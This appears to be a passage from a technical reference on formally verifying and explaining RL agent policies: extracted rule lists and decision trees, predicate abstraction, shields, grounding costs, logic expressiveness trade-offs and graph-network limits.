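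This is reasoning from the list, not an observed run, although the KeyDoor lists that Claude repaired contained a similar trap.

His test results don't show how often the trap occurs in the key-and-door scene. An agent caught in the trap can't succeed, and on 16×16 grids the lists had a success rate of 100%, averaged over the middle half of the fifteen networks. On 8×8 grids, the size used in training, the lists' average return was 0.950, compared with 0.968 for one kind of decision tree using the same predicates. If about 2% of episodes ended in the trap and earned nothing, that would explain the difference, but so would slightly longer routes.

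A reachability check could settle the question for a given grid size. A program would start from every permitted layout, apply the list's action, record the resulting state and continue until no new states appear. Because the rules and the grid are both deterministic, a run that returns to an earlier state will repeat itself forever, so the check finds every endless loop as well as every forbidden toggle.

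### Any number of doors

A reachability check on an 8×8 grid proves nothing about a 16×16 grid, and Garrido-Merchán's transfer results are tests rather than proofs. The proof for the shortened list does cover every grid size, because it uses only the truth values of seven conditions and a fact about locked doors that holds on any grid.

With several doors and keys, the requirement needs quantifiers. Suppose the only rule that toggles is:

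```
toggle ← facing(agent, d) ∧ opens(k, d) ∧ carrying(agent, k)
```

To prove that this rule meets the owner's requirement for every door, we assume the opposite:

1. Suppose the agent toggles while facing a locked door, d₀, and is carrying no key that opens d₀.
2. Since the agent toggled, the rule applied to some door d₁ and some key k₁. The agent is therefore facing d₁ and carrying k₁, which opens d₁.
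3. The agent faces at most one door at a time, so d₁ and d₀ are the same door.
4. The agent is therefore carrying a key that opens d₀, which contradicts the assumption.

The argument is the same for any number of doors, but it depends on the fact in step 3. Without that fact, a solver could return a state in which the agent faces two doors and has the key to only one.

Checking requirements about what eventually happens, such as the agent always reaching the goal, takes a longer argument that links each step to the next. Solvers can't always answer questions that contain quantifiers, even in principle.

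### Proofs about extracted decision trees

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) extracted decision trees from neural networks so that solvers could check the trees. Its method, VIPER, is a version of DAgger that favours training examples from states where the wrong action would do more harm. The tree can then use fewer branches for states where mistakes hardly matter, and VIPER's trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. A tree is also easier to turn into a formula than an ordered list of rules, because exactly one leaf applies in each state. The formula for a leaf therefore doesn't have to include the condition that all earlier rules failed to apply, as the formula for a rule in an ordered list does.

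One test used a toy version of Pong in which a ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, with a paddle at the bottom. Five numbers describe the state: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. The requirement is that whenever the ball reaches the bottom, the paddle is there to meet it.

Because the game has no end, Bastani and colleagues check a claim about a limited number of steps: if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps. The ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step, so 40 steps are enough for it to travel down and back up. Each return satisfies the starting condition again, so if the claim holds, the ball keeps returning and the player never loses. A property that is true at the start and keeps being restored in this way is called an inductive invariant.

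The tree divides the possible states into regions. Within each region the next state is a linear function of the present one, so the whole claim becomes a formula built from linear inequalities, which standard solvers can handle. (In the printed formula for the ball's movement, an "or" joins the regions where there should be an "and". With "or", the ball could jump anywhere and the check would always fail, so the program presumably used the correct version.)

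The solver found a counterexample to the claim that the tree never loses. Bastani and colleagues removed it by making the paddle slightly longer, so their proof applies to a slightly easier game. They proved less in their other tests. They had no formulas for how the original Atari game moves, so they could only check whether small changes in the input alter the tree's action. For a cart that balances a pole, they describe a check that the pole stays up for ten steps, using a linear approximation of the physics.

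These are all proofs about trees. They are directly useful if the tree then runs in place of the network.

### Checking the network itself

Predicates can also help check a network without a student. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, group numerical states by the truth values they give to a chosen set of predicates. Each group is an *abstract state*. The program draws an arrow from one abstract state to another if, in at least one numerical state in the first, the network chooses an action that leads to a state in the second. If no path of arrows connects the starting states to an unsafe state, the network is safe.

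In the paper's small example, the state consists of two whole numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 5, and the only predicate is x ≥ y. One action is available when x ≥ y and reduces x by 1. The predicate is true in 21 of the 36 states, but the action makes it false in only five of them, where x and y are equal and greater than zero. If the network chooses another action in all five, there is no arrow from "true" to "false".

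The program uses a solver to check whether there is a state with x ≥ y in which a given action leads to x < y and the network's output for that action is larger than its outputs for the other actions. The solver's formula includes the network, with a constraint for each artificial neuron.

The same kind of test can check whether the network prefers toggling in *any* of the numerical states in which the key-and-door agent stands at the locked door without the key. Single trials couldn't establish this. If the solver proves that the network never prefers toggling in these states, the network meets the requirement in all of them.

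The difficulty is the size of the formula. The networks that Vinzent and colleagues check use neurons that output max(x, 0), known as ReLU neurons. Each has two cases, so 100 of them have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Vinzent and colleagues avoid many of the expensive tests by trying cheaper ones first:

- Ignore the network and ask whether the action could lead from one group to the other at all.
- Ignore the action's effects and ask whether the network ever chooses it in the first group.
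- Let whole numbers take fractional values, so that a faster solver made for networks can do the work.

These tests are more permissive than the full one, so if any of them finds no solution, the full test has none either. In experiments with tasks such as stacking blocks and sliding tiles, the method was practical only with such shortcuts. With them, it could outperform both listing every reachable state and checking runs of limited length.

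A path to an unsafe state doesn't prove that the network is unsafe. One arrow may enter a group at one numerical state while the next leaves it from another, so no real run follows both. In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023), Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann extend the method with counterexample-guided refinement, which adds predicates to rule out such false paths. In the 2022 version, a person supplies all the predicates, which *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) considers a serious limitation. That version also requires access to the network's weights and a formal model of the task, and most of its optimisations work only for ReLU neurons. Garrido-Merchán's networks use tanh, so the 2022 tool couldn't check them as they are.

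"Safe" here means only that the agent never reaches a state listed as unsafe. An agent that endlessly toggles a locked door passes this check unless someone lists that situation as unsafe. In the model Vinzent and colleagues use, a policy can even choose an impossible action, which ends the run. They leave checking for stuck agents to future work because the formulas would be considerably more complex.

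Other methods divide the numerical inputs directly. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a program that calculates upper and lower limits on a network's outputs over a region of states. If the limits show that the network always or never chooses a certain action there, the program stops dividing that region. Otherwise it splits the region and repeats the calculation on each part, down to a set precision.

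Plotting the network's choices can't replace verification. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) includes a plot of the instructions from a network that warns pilots of possible collisions. The network seems to give the same instruction throughout one part of the plot, but the plot comes from a finite number of points. The researchers needed a verification tool to establish what the network does between those points.

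### Enforcing a requirement while the agent runs

If nobody can prove that an agent meets a requirement, a separate program, often called a shield, can intervene whenever the agent is about to break it.

*A Simple Integration of Epistemic Logic and Reinforcement Learning* (Engesser, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield for a game in which an agent crosses a 7×7 grid containing two hidden monsters, called wumpuses. Entering a wumpus's cell is fatal, but the cells next to it smell. The shield allows a move only if the agent's beliefs imply that the next cell is safe. The program tests whether those beliefs and the rules of the game could all be true with a wumpus in that cell, and the shield blocks the move if they could.

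Suppose the agent starts in the bottom left corner, cell (1, 1), and smells nothing, so both neighbouring cells are safe. It moves right to (2, 1) and notices a smell. A wumpus could be at (3, 1) or (2, 2), so the shield only allows the agent to go back or stay put. The agent returns to (1, 1) and then moves up to (1, 2), where there is no smell. This proves that (2, 2) is safe, so the agent may now enter it.

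Over ten training runs of about 30,000 episodes each, the shielded agents never died, while agents without a shield sometimes did. The shielded agents also had the best overall results, measured as the share of successes minus the share of deaths, but they took more steps to reach the goal.

A shield's safety depends on the agent's beliefs and background facts being true. If the agent failed to notice a smell, the shield could approve a fatal move. Missing facts make the shield too cautious. Engesser and colleagues list two logically equivalent facts separately: every cell next to a wumpus smells, and a cell without a smell has no wumpus next to it. If the program used only the listed facts, the agent could never infer from a smell that a wumpus was near, so it couldn't locate both wumpuses and conclude that the remaining cells were safe.

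The shield uses propositional logic extended with beliefs, so its condition for moving up has a separate part for every cell. A first-order version could use one sentence for a grid of any size. According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated shields mainly in small worlds with discrete states.

A shield also needs a good replacement for each action it blocks. When an agent following Garrido-Merchán's rule list tries to toggle the door without the key, the shield can block that action and apply the next rule that fits, which sends the agent to fetch the key. If the shield makes the agent wait instead, the agent still meets the requirement but stays at the door forever.

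When the optional steering module of Duttagupta and colleagues replaces an action, it chooses the one that earned the most reward in similar past states. In ten test episodes with the user-scheduling agent, this raised the median total reward by 11.76%, compared with 0.07% for METIS, an older method based on decision trees. The module compares rewards for single steps, so it can miss an action that leads to more reward later.

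An operator can restrict the search with a logical condition. In one experiment, Duttagupta and colleagues banned the agent from serving user 6 for about 500 steps, using the condition `notSchedule(a_t, 6)`. The module considered only past actions that left out user 6, and the agent earned more reward than it did without intervention. When the researchers instead removed user 6 from the agent's chosen actions, its total reward quickly fell behind.

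This comparison favours the module, which also improves choices that have nothing to do with user 6. A fairer test would let both versions choose high-reward actions. The module's atoms, such as `sched(0, Q3, 75)`, don't show whether the agent served user 6, so a program also has to check the original action. To guarantee the ban, the module would also need a rule for when no similar past state offers a permitted action.

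Requirements can also take the form of penalties. In Merhout and Inclezan's nurse-scheduling program, an understaffed shift adds 5 penalty points plus 1 for each missing nurse, and ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3. The program minimises the total, so it will leave a shift one nurse short (6 points) if the only alternative is to ignore three preferences (9 points). A separate strict rule prevents it from leaving a shift with no nurses. Penalties suit requirements that the program may break to meet others, but they can't guarantee that it will never break a particular one.

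### From a proof about the student to the network

A solver might prove that a student never toggles a locked door without the key. That proof applies to the student's teacher only if someone also proves a connection between the two.

The simplest connection between the student and the teacher is that they choose the same action in every state the student can reach. If they start in the same state, they then take the same first action, face the same possible next states, and so on, so everything proved about the student's runs is also true of the teacher's. If they disagree in even one of those states, this no longer follows, because the teacher may reach states that the proof didn't cover.

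A requirement about single decisions needs less agreement between the teacher and the student. They may disagree about when to walk or turn, as long as the teacher toggles only in states where the student does too. This must hold wherever the teacher might face the locked door without the key, including states the student never enters.

High fidelity doesn't establish either connection. If a student disagreed with its teacher in 1% of KeyDoor's 16,944 states, the proof wouldn't cover the teacher's choice in about 169 states, and the teacher could take the forbidden action in any of them. Similar returns don't establish them either, because return bounds limit the difference in average reward, not what happens in a particular state.

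In KeyDoor, a program can check the network by running it in every state. Larger tasks require one of the methods for checking networks directly. If such a method can prove that the network never toggles without the key, the proof about the student is unnecessary, but the student may still be useful for choosing which states and predicates to examine.

The proof must also be about the version of the network that people use. A network that samples its actions with softmax gives every action a probability above zero, so it can't meet a requirement that it *never* toggle in some state. One can only prove that a violation is unlikely. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this by calculating upper and lower limits on the probability of each action in each group of states. Even if the probability of toggling without the key is at most 0.1% on each visit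 to the door, the probability of at least one violation in 100 visits can be as high as 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

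## What more expressive logic costs

A solver can check Garrido-Merchán's eight-rule list for forbidden toggling by searching only 128 combinations of seven conditions. But if a requirement covers every door in any building, there is no finite list of combinations to search. In *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Levesque and Brachman (1985) argue that reasoning unavoidably becomes harder as a language becomes more expressive, and that the difficulty can rise very steeply.

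Their explanation is that extra expressive power mostly lets people leave things unsaid. The statement `carrying(agent, key1) ∨ carrying(agent, key2)` doesn't specify which of two keys the agent has, and `∃k carrying(agent, k)` doesn't even limit the possibilities to those two. A program that draws conclusions from such statements has to cover every case they allow. Brachman and Levesque (2005) note in lecture slides that n either-or statements produce 2ⁿ cases, so thirty produce about a billion.

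A language without "or" can still require reasoning by cases. Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, warn that the difficulty of reasoning is "perilously sensitive to small changes in the representation language". Their example is a small language for describing kinds of things, with neither "not" nor "or". A program has to decide whether everything that fits one description must also fit another. In the simplest version, the time needed grows with the square of the descriptions' length. Adding an operator that lets a description mention "every locked door" of a room, and not just "every door", makes the problem as hard as deciding whether a propositional formula is always true.

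Suppose, for example, that two facts hold in a building:

- Every room with a locked door is dark.
- Every room whose locked doors are all red is dark.

It follows that every room is dark, but proving this takes two cases, even though neither fact contains "or". A room with a locked door is dark by the first fact. If a room has no locked doors, "all its locked doors are red" is true because there are none, so the room is dark by the second fact.

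These results concern the worst case, and Levesque and Brachman accept that a program may answer most questions quickly. They object that nobody can say what an average question looks like, and that a robot can't wait indefinitely for an answer. Doyle and Patil replied that restricted languages can't express what many applications need, and that worst-case time is a poor measure of usefulness. Which side is right depends on the task. An explanation that must accompany each decision needs a guaranteed time limit, but a safety check before an agent goes into service could run for a week.

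### One known state or every possible state

A state map returns every atom that is true in a state, so any atom it leaves out is false. Levesque and Brachman call this database form. Because the truth value of every atom is known, reasoning reduces to calculation. To check whether the agent is carrying a key to every locked door, a program goes through the doors and, for each one, through the keys. With 100 doors and 100 keys, that is at most 10,000 combinations.

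Even this simple calculation relies on assumptions. Levesque and Brachman describe a university database that lists two computer science courses and returns "2" when asked how many there are. The listed atoms alone don't imply this answer, because two names might refer to the same course and there might be unlisted courses. A program that counts locked doors makes the same assumptions, so its count is wrong if a detector reports one door under two names.

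Deciding whether a requirement holds in *every* state means covering every combination of true and false atoms. For the same 100 doors and 100 keys, the 10,000 atoms of the form `opens(k, d)` alone allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ states. Solvers can often rule out huge numbers of these states at once, but no known method can always do so.

Explaining a past decision usually requires only a calculation in a known state, while checking a requirement involves all possible states. The shield for the wumpus game falls in between, because a smell leaves several places where the monster could be and the shield has to consider each one.

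### What each language adds

A problem is *polynomial* if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. For an *NP-complete* problem, a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, but no known method can always find a solution or rule one out in polynomial time. The same is true of *co-NP-complete* problems, with counterexamples in place of solutions. *PSPACE-complete* problems are at least as hard as both.

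| Language | A property it can newly express | Cost in one known state | Cost over all states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground statements | The agent never toggles door 1 without key 1 | One pass through the statement | Co-NP-complete |
| Datalog rules | Some chain of open doors leads to the goal | Polynomial for fixed rules, exponential if the rules can grow too | Undecidable whether two rule sets always give the same answers |
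| Answer set programs | Some assignment gives each robot a different shelf | NP-complete, even without variables | Co-NP-complete without variables |
| First-order formulas over a given finite set of objects | Every locked door has a key that some robot carries | Polynomial for a fixed formula, PSPACE-complete if the formula can grow | No harder than co-NP for a fixed formula |
| Full first-order logic | The same, for any number of doors and robots | No general method if there are infinitely many objects | Undecidable |

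The entries for answer set programs assume that no rule has an "or" in its conclusion, which would make them harder.

The logics in the table aren't strictly ordered by expressiveness, because Datalog and first-order logic can each express things the other can't. Datalog rules can refer to themselves, as in FOIL's definition of `can_reach`, so they can define a chain of any length, which no first-order formula can do. First-order formulas can freely combine "not", "for every" and "for some", which basic Datalog can't.

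Datalog also excludes functions, such as `do(a, s)`, which builds a new situation from an old one. Levesque and Brachman note that once rules contain functions, no algorithm can decide in every case whether even a single ground atom follows from them. A Prolog program may therefore run forever on a simple-looking query.

### Questions with no general method

A yes-or-no problem is *undecidable* if no program can always stop with the right answer. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that it is undecidable whether a first-order sentence is true in every possible world.

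To see why, imagine an agent in a corridor with an unlimited row of doors. It moves one door at a time and can open or close the door in front of it. Its rules depend on whether that door is open and which of a few internal modes the agent is in. The doors work as memory, with open for 1 and closed for 0, and this is enough to carry out any computation. Deciding whether such an agent ever stops is therefore as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, and Turing proved that no program can always do this. First-order sentences can describe the corridor and the rules, so a program that could decide every first-order question could also decide whether the agent stops.

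Some individual questions can still be answered even though the logic is undecidable. For example, the four-step proof that a rule never toggles a locked door without the key covers any number of doors. If a requirement follows from the known facts, a suitable program will eventually find a proof. If it doesn't, the program may run forever, so while the program is still running, the user can't tell whether waiting longer would help.

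Real buildings are finite, but checking only finite buildings just reverses the problem. A program can try buildings with one door, then two, then three, and will eventually find any counterexample. However, Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no method can confirm every sentence that is true in all finite worlds. In practice, people set a time limit and accept "unknown" as an answer. Levesque and Brachman consider an "unknown" much less serious than a wrong "yes", but the result then depends on the program and its time limit as well as on the logic.

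### Restrictions that keep questions decidable

A designer can avoid undecidability by restricting the formulas. The *Bernays–Schönfinkel* class allows no functions and requires every "for some" to come before every "for every". The check for forbidden toggling is in this class. A counterexample consists of the agent, a locked door d₀ it faces without the right key, and the door d₁ and key k₁ that made the rule apply. The rest of the check consists of "for every" statements, such as that any two doors the agent faces are the same door.

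Removing objects can't make a "for every" statement false. If a building with a thousand doors contained a counterexample, we could remove everything except the four objects involved in it, and the counterexample would remain. A program therefore only needs to search worlds with at most four objects to prove the requirement for buildings of every size. The search always ends, though the time it takes can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

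The fact "every door has a key that opens it" doesn't fit the pattern, because it puts "for some" after "for every". Types can sometimes still limit the number of objects needed. If doors require keys but keys don't require more doors, the two doors in the example add at most two keys, so six objects are enough. There is no such limit with a fact like "every room has another room to its right", because each new room requires another.

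Another decidable fragment permits only two variables, although a formula can reuse them. This one says that x is next to something that is next to a locked door:

```
∃y ( next_to(x, y) ∧ ∃x ( next_to(y, x) ∧ locked(x) ) )
```

The inner x refers to a new object, and the formula can no longer refer to the original one. Two variables are enough for the owner's requirement, which mentions one door and one key at a time, but not for saying that if a is left of b and b is left of c, then a is left of c. The two-variable fragment stays decidable if we add counting, such as "at most one key" or "at least three doors". With three variables, the problem is undecidable again.

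Neither fragment is designed for questions about what happens over unlimited time. *Bounded situation calculus theories* describe worlds where new objects can keep arriving, but the number of atoms true at any moment stays below a fixed limit. A warehouse might handle new parcels forever and never hold more than 50 at once. Giuseppe De Giacomo, Yves Lespérance and Fabio Patrizi proved that a program can decide a broad class of questions about such worlds, such as whether the warehouse can always be emptied again. This is possible because the parcels' names don't matter, so the infinitely many situations reduce to a finite number of patterns.

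### Replacing variables with objects

Many solvers accept only statements without variables, so a program first has to replace each rule with one copy for every way of assigning objects to its variables. This is called *grounding*. A rule with v variables over n objects has nᵛ copies.

Suppose a warehouse has four robots and 16 cells in a 4×4 grid. A robot should wait if another robot could move into the same cell:

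```
wait(r) ← at(r, a) ∧ at(q, b) ∧ next_to(a, c) ∧ next_to(b, c) ∧ r ≠ q
```

The rule has five variables and there are 20 objects, so it has 20⁵ = 3.2 million copies. Doubling the number of objects would multiply this by 32. Most of the copies are nonsense, such as those in which a cell stands on a robot, and a good program never writes them out.

| What the program takes into account | Copies of the rule |
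|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,200,000 |
| r and q are different robots; a, b and c are cells | 49,152 |
| Also, which cells are next to each other | 1,824 |
| Also, where each robot is now | At most 48 |

The last row is available only when the state is known. To check all states, a program has to allow for the robots being anywhere, which takes 38 times as many copies in this example.

Rewriting the rule helps as well:

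```
can_enter(r, c) ← at(r, a) ∧ next_to(a, c)
wait(r)         ← can_enter(r, c) ∧ can_enter(q, c) ∧ r ≠ q
```

The two rules together mean the same as the original, but each has only three variables. Even without types or other information, they have 2 × 20³ = 16,000 copies, 200 times fewer than the original rule. The number of copies depends mainly on how many variables a single rule contains, so adding a predicate to split a rule can reduce the total.

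### Quantifiers in a reward machine

Quantifiers can also make learning easier. *FORM* (Ardon, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, 2025) uses them in *reward machines*, which track an agent's progress when the reward depends on what it has already done. A reward machine has a few states joined by labelled arrows, and it moves along an arrow when that arrow's label becomes true.

In one task, the agent has to visit all the yellow checkpoints on a grid, then any blue one, and then the goal. With propositional labels, the machine needs a separate state for each set of yellow checkpoints the agent may have visited, so n checkpoints require 2ⁿ states. In a first-order machine, a single arrow labelled `∀X yellow(X)` replaces all these states, and one labelled `∃X blue(X)` replaces the separate arrows for each blue checkpoint.

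Ardon and colleagues learn the machines with ILASP, which chooses from a list of possible rules. The table shows the results of applying their formulas to this task. The first row has 12 checkpoints in six colours, and the second row adds four more yellow ones. The states include one for failure.

| Yellow checkpoints | Propositional machine | First-order machine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 states, 1,560 possible rules | 5 states, 648 possible rules |
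| 6 | 67 states, 291,720 possible rules | 5 states, 744 possible rules |

Quantifiers help most when they reduce the number of states in the machine. In the hardest experiment, the agent had to visit any blue checkpoint, all the yellow ones, checkpoint 7 and the goal. The propositional learner ran out of time, while the first-order learner found the right machine. In another task, the agent had to visit any green checkpoint except one and avoid lava. The two learners' machines had the same number of states, and the agents did about equally well.

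A machine that was learned with two yellow checkpoints also worked unchanged with four and six, and reusing it made learning much faster. The agent still had to retrain the part of its policy that visits the yellow checkpoints.

That policy brings back some of the complexity. It needs a record of which checkpoints the agent has visited, so the program adds one true-or-false input for each checkpoint. With six checkpoints, these inputs have 64 combinations, which the propositional machine represents with 64 of its 67 states. A neural network can treat similar combinations alike, so replacing the states with inputs is often worthwhile, but it doesn't make the agent's task simpler.

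The labels use only a small part of first-order logic. Each quantifier applies to a single atom, so a label can't require that every locked door has a key that the agent is carrying. "All" also has an unusual meaning, because the label becomes true once the agent has seen every yellow checkpoint at some point since the machine entered its present state. The program compiles its list of checkpoints from recorded episodes, so a checkpoint that never appeared in those episodes wouldn't count.

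### What a graph network can't distinguish

Limits on expressiveness apply to neural networks too. Ståhlberg and Geffner's agents and *Vejde* use graph networks, which can handle any number of objects. *Vejde* describes using them as trading readable rules for flexibility. Each object has a list of numbers, which each layer of the network updates using the lists of connected objects.

A procedure called colour refinement shows what such a network can distinguish. All objects of the same kind start with the same colour. In each round, every object gets a new colour based on its old colour and how many neighbours it has of each colour. If two objects always have the same colour, a standard graph network calculates the same numbers for both, whatever its weights are. Jin-Yi Cai, Martin Fürer and Neil Immerman proved in 1992 that colour refinement distinguishes exactly the same graphs as two-variable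 logic with counting.

Suppose one building has twelve rooms in a single ring, and another has two separate rings of six. Every room in both buildings has two neighbours, each of which also has two neighbours, and so on. All the rooms therefore keep the same colour, and the network must give the same answer for both buildings, even if the question is whether every room can be reached from every other. Three variables are enough to tell the buildings apart. Only the large ring has two rooms exactly six steps apart, and a formula that says so needs one variable for each of those rooms and a third to trace the path between them.

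Drexler, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies*, looked for such cases in 18 kinds of planning puzzle. In 11 of them, colour refinement distinguished all the states that differed. A stronger version, which matches three-variable logic with counting, did so in all 18. Colour refinement failed in Grid, a puzzle in which an agent moves keys past locked doors. Among about 370,000 different Grid states, it couldn't separate 42 pairs. In 38 of those pairs, the two states were different distances from the goal, so a graph network can't learn the right distance for both.

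Some failures depend on how a program turns atoms into a graph. In the puzzle Ferry, colour refinement couldn't distinguish two cars at their own destinations from two cars at each other's. A two-variable formula can do this easily:

```
∀x ∀y ( target(x, y) → at(x, y) )
```

But the program turned each atom into extra points in the graph, which separated `target(x, y)` from `at(x, y)`. Marking each goal atom as true or false solved the problem in Ferry and reduced the 42 pairs to 24 in Grid.

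Finding no such pairs is weaker evidence, because the search covers only the puzzles someone tried. Earlier work argued that the puzzle Rovers requires three variables, and Drexler and colleagues suspect they found no failures there because their examples weren't varied enough.

Ståhlberg and Geffner chose mostly puzzles whose states can be distinguished with two variables, so their success rates don't show how graph networks perform on puzzles that need more. A network that can distinguish the states may still fail to learn a solution. In Hiking, their agents solved none of the 100 tests because random exploration almost never produced a useful attempt.

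This limit also affects explanations, because a rule that gives different actions for two states the network can't distinguish must differ from the network in at least one of them.

### Rules about numbers

Some agents receive only measurements, such as a pole's angle and speed, so there are no objects for variables to stand for. Rules can still compare each measurement with thresholds. Garrido-Merchán uses B − 1 thresholds to divide each measurement's range into B intervals. With d measurements, this divides the possible inputs into Bᵈ cells, and a list of such rules must choose the same action throughout each cell.

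Suppose two measurements, x and y, are both evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the network pushes right when x is at least y. With B = 10, the slanted boundary between the two actions crosses 10 of the 100 cells. Any rule list gets half of each of those cells wrong, so it disagrees with the network in at least 5% of cases. With B = 100, the minimum disagreement is 0.5%.

Garrido-Merchán proves that, in general, the smallest possible disagreement shrinks in proportion to 1/B, because a boundary crosses on the order of Bᵈ⁻¹ of the Bᵈ cells. The proof assumes that the network's inputs are spread out and that the boundary has a finite area. No rule list over these cells can beat this rate for slanted boundaries, but if the boundary runs parallel to the axes, a threshold in exactly the right place removes the disagreement.

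The number of cells on the boundary grows exponentially with the number of measurements. At B = 50, a slanted boundary crosses about 50 cells with two measurements and on the order of 50⁷ (781 billion) with eight.

Garrido-Merchán's proof counts cells, although his summary describes the result as a minimum number of *rules*. One rule can cover many cells. If the network compares only two of its eight measurements, for example, about B rules mentioning just those two are enough, even though the boundary still crosses on the order of B⁷ cells. The count becomes an obstacle when the decision depends on many measurements at once.

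He tested rule lists on three standard control tasks: keeping a pole upright on a moving cart (CartPole), swinging up an arm with two joints (Acrobot), and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). Higher returns are better in all three, including Acrobot, where all returns are negative. The rule lists were trained with DAgger. The numbers of rules are approximate.

| Task | Measurements | Network | Rule list, B = 2 | Rule list, B = 12 |
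|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 489.8 | 210 (9 rules) | 479.6 (120 rules) |
| Acrobot | 6 | −84.3 | −87.2 (12 rules) | −84.7 (85 rules) |
| LunarLander | 8 | 221 | −201 (20 rules) | 155 (300 rules) |

The finest list matched the network in Acrobot and nearly matched it in CartPole, but in LunarLander it agreed with the network in only about 78% of states. Garrido-Merchán attributes this gap to LunarLander's larger number of measurements. Three tasks are too few to establish this, since LunarLander also has more actions and requires a delicate landing, and Acrobot was no harder to imitate than CartPole despite having two more measurements.

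Finer rules didn't always improve returns, which dipped at B = 4 in CartPole and at B = 3 in Acrobot. Agreement with the network was also a poor guide to performance. The nine-rule list for CartPole matched the network in about 90% of states but earned less than half the network's return, because small errors built up until the pole fell.

Decision trees did better than the rule lists. Averaged over six values of B, the lists earned 78.5 points less than CART trees and 76.2 less than VIPER trees in CartPole, and 15.0 and 14.0 less in Acrobot. Garrido-Merchán labels the Acrobot result "matches" in his table, but the lists did slightly worse in all fifteen cases, and the confidence intervals exclude zero. The lists beat an older method, in which unordered rules vote, by about 60 points on both tasks. Garrido-Merchán tested no trees on LunarLander.

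The averages include the coarsest lists, which makes the CartPole gap look larger than it is for the finest lists. The highest possible return is 500, so a tree could beat the lists at B = 12 by at most about 20 points.

A likely reason the lists lost is that Garrido-Merchán's learner allows at most three conditions per rule, whereas his proof uses up to two for each measurement, or sixteen for LunarLander. He argues instead that an ordered list can't share tests between rules as a tree does, but any tree can be rewritten as an ordered list with one rule for each leaf, so the form itself can't be the reason. The position of the thresholds may also matter in Acrobot. When he placed them as a tree would, the average return rose by 19.0 points, more than the lists had lost by, but in CartPole the same change lowered it by 47.6.

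### Choosing a language

Levesque and Brachman conclude that no single language is best, which suggests writing down the questions first and then choosing the weakest language that can express them. Krötzsch (2014) supports a similar approach in *P ≠ P*, which compares reasoning problems by the query language they require. If a problem needs only an ordinary database query, people can use existing database software, which is fast and well tested.

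For the key-and-door agent, the choice depends on a few properties of the question:

- To explain actions in recorded states, a program only has to evaluate ground atoms and rules.
- To check one building, it can ground the requirement and give it to a propositional solver.
- A question about paths of any length needs recursion, so Datalog is a natural choice.
- Answer set programs suit questions that involve exceptions or a search for a permitted plan.
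- For a requirement about single decisions in buildings of any size, the designer should try to put every "for some" before every "for every" in the formula for a counterexample.
- Whether the agent always reaches the goal on a grid of any size is generally beyond these methods. The designer can check particular sizes or look for a proof by hand.

A system can use different languages for different questions. Levesque and Brachman describe KRYPTON, a system with a general theorem prover for facts about the world and a faster, specialised program for comparing descriptions.

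A designer can also keep the logic simple by computing some of the harder facts outside it. For example, Garrido-Merchán's rules use only the result of a path search. This takes little computation when the state is known. But a solver that considers all states treats the result as one more atom that could be true or false, so it may consider impossible cases, such as a clear path through a locked door. The designer can either add facts to rule these cases out or describe the grid and its paths in Datalog, a more expressive language that is harder to reason with.

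## Testing whether the rules are faithful and understandable

Someone who publishes rules for a trained agent may be making any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The rules choose the same actions as the network | Run both on the same states and count the disagreements |
| The rules earn the same return | Let the rules act in place of the network and compare the rewards |
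| The network itself uses the named predicates | Change what the network computes internally and see whether its action changes as the rules predict |
| People understand the rules | Ask people who have read the rules to predict actions or find faults |

Garrido-Merchán proves that if the rules match the greedy network in every state it visits, the two earn the same return. Equal returns don't prove that the rules match the network, because different routes can earn the same return, and some of his programs outperform the networks they came from. He doesn't measure whether people understand his programs, but treats readability as a stand-in for what people want from it, such as being able to audit or challenge a decision.

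### What matching actions can't show

A table that stores an action for each of KeyDoor's 16,944 states could agree with a rule list in every state without containing any predicates. Counting agreements therefore can't show whether a network works like the table, like the rules, or in some other way.

Agreement can't even settle which predicates belong in the rules. In the key-and-door scene, the key leaves the floor when the agent picks it up, so `carrying(agent, key)` is true exactly when `on_floor(key)` is false. These two rules therefore give the same result in every state the agent can reach:

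```
toggle ← facing(agent, door) ∧ carrying(agent, key)
toggle ← facing(agent, door) ∧ ¬on_floor(key)
```

Testing the network at the locked door of a grid with no key would tell them apart, but would still check only inputs and outputs. To find out whether a network computes a predicate internally, researchers often start with a probe, a small classifier that learns to read the predicate's truth value from the activity of the network's neurons. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A stronger test is to alter the activity so that it represents "not carrying the key", changing nothing else, and see whether the network stops toggling. The studies of extracted rules in this reference compare only actions or returns, so they don't test whether the network uses the predicates internally. When the rules are themselves the policy, researchers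 still need to check that each predicate means what its name suggests, because training can change its meaning.

### Four measures for a set of rules

Veronese and colleagues object that research on explaining agents relies mostly on user studies, whose results depend on the audience. In their July 2026 paper on inductive logic programming, they define four measures that need no users:

```
activation rate of action a
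    = (steps where the agent took a and the rules derive a)
      ÷ (steps where the agent took a)

feature coverage of predicate f
    = (conditions that use f) ÷ (all conditions in the rules)

syntactic distance for action a
    = 1 − |B₁ ∩ B₂| ÷ |B₁ ∪ B₂|

semantic distance in state s
    = 1 − |D₁ ∩ D₂| ÷ |D₁ ∪ D₂|
```

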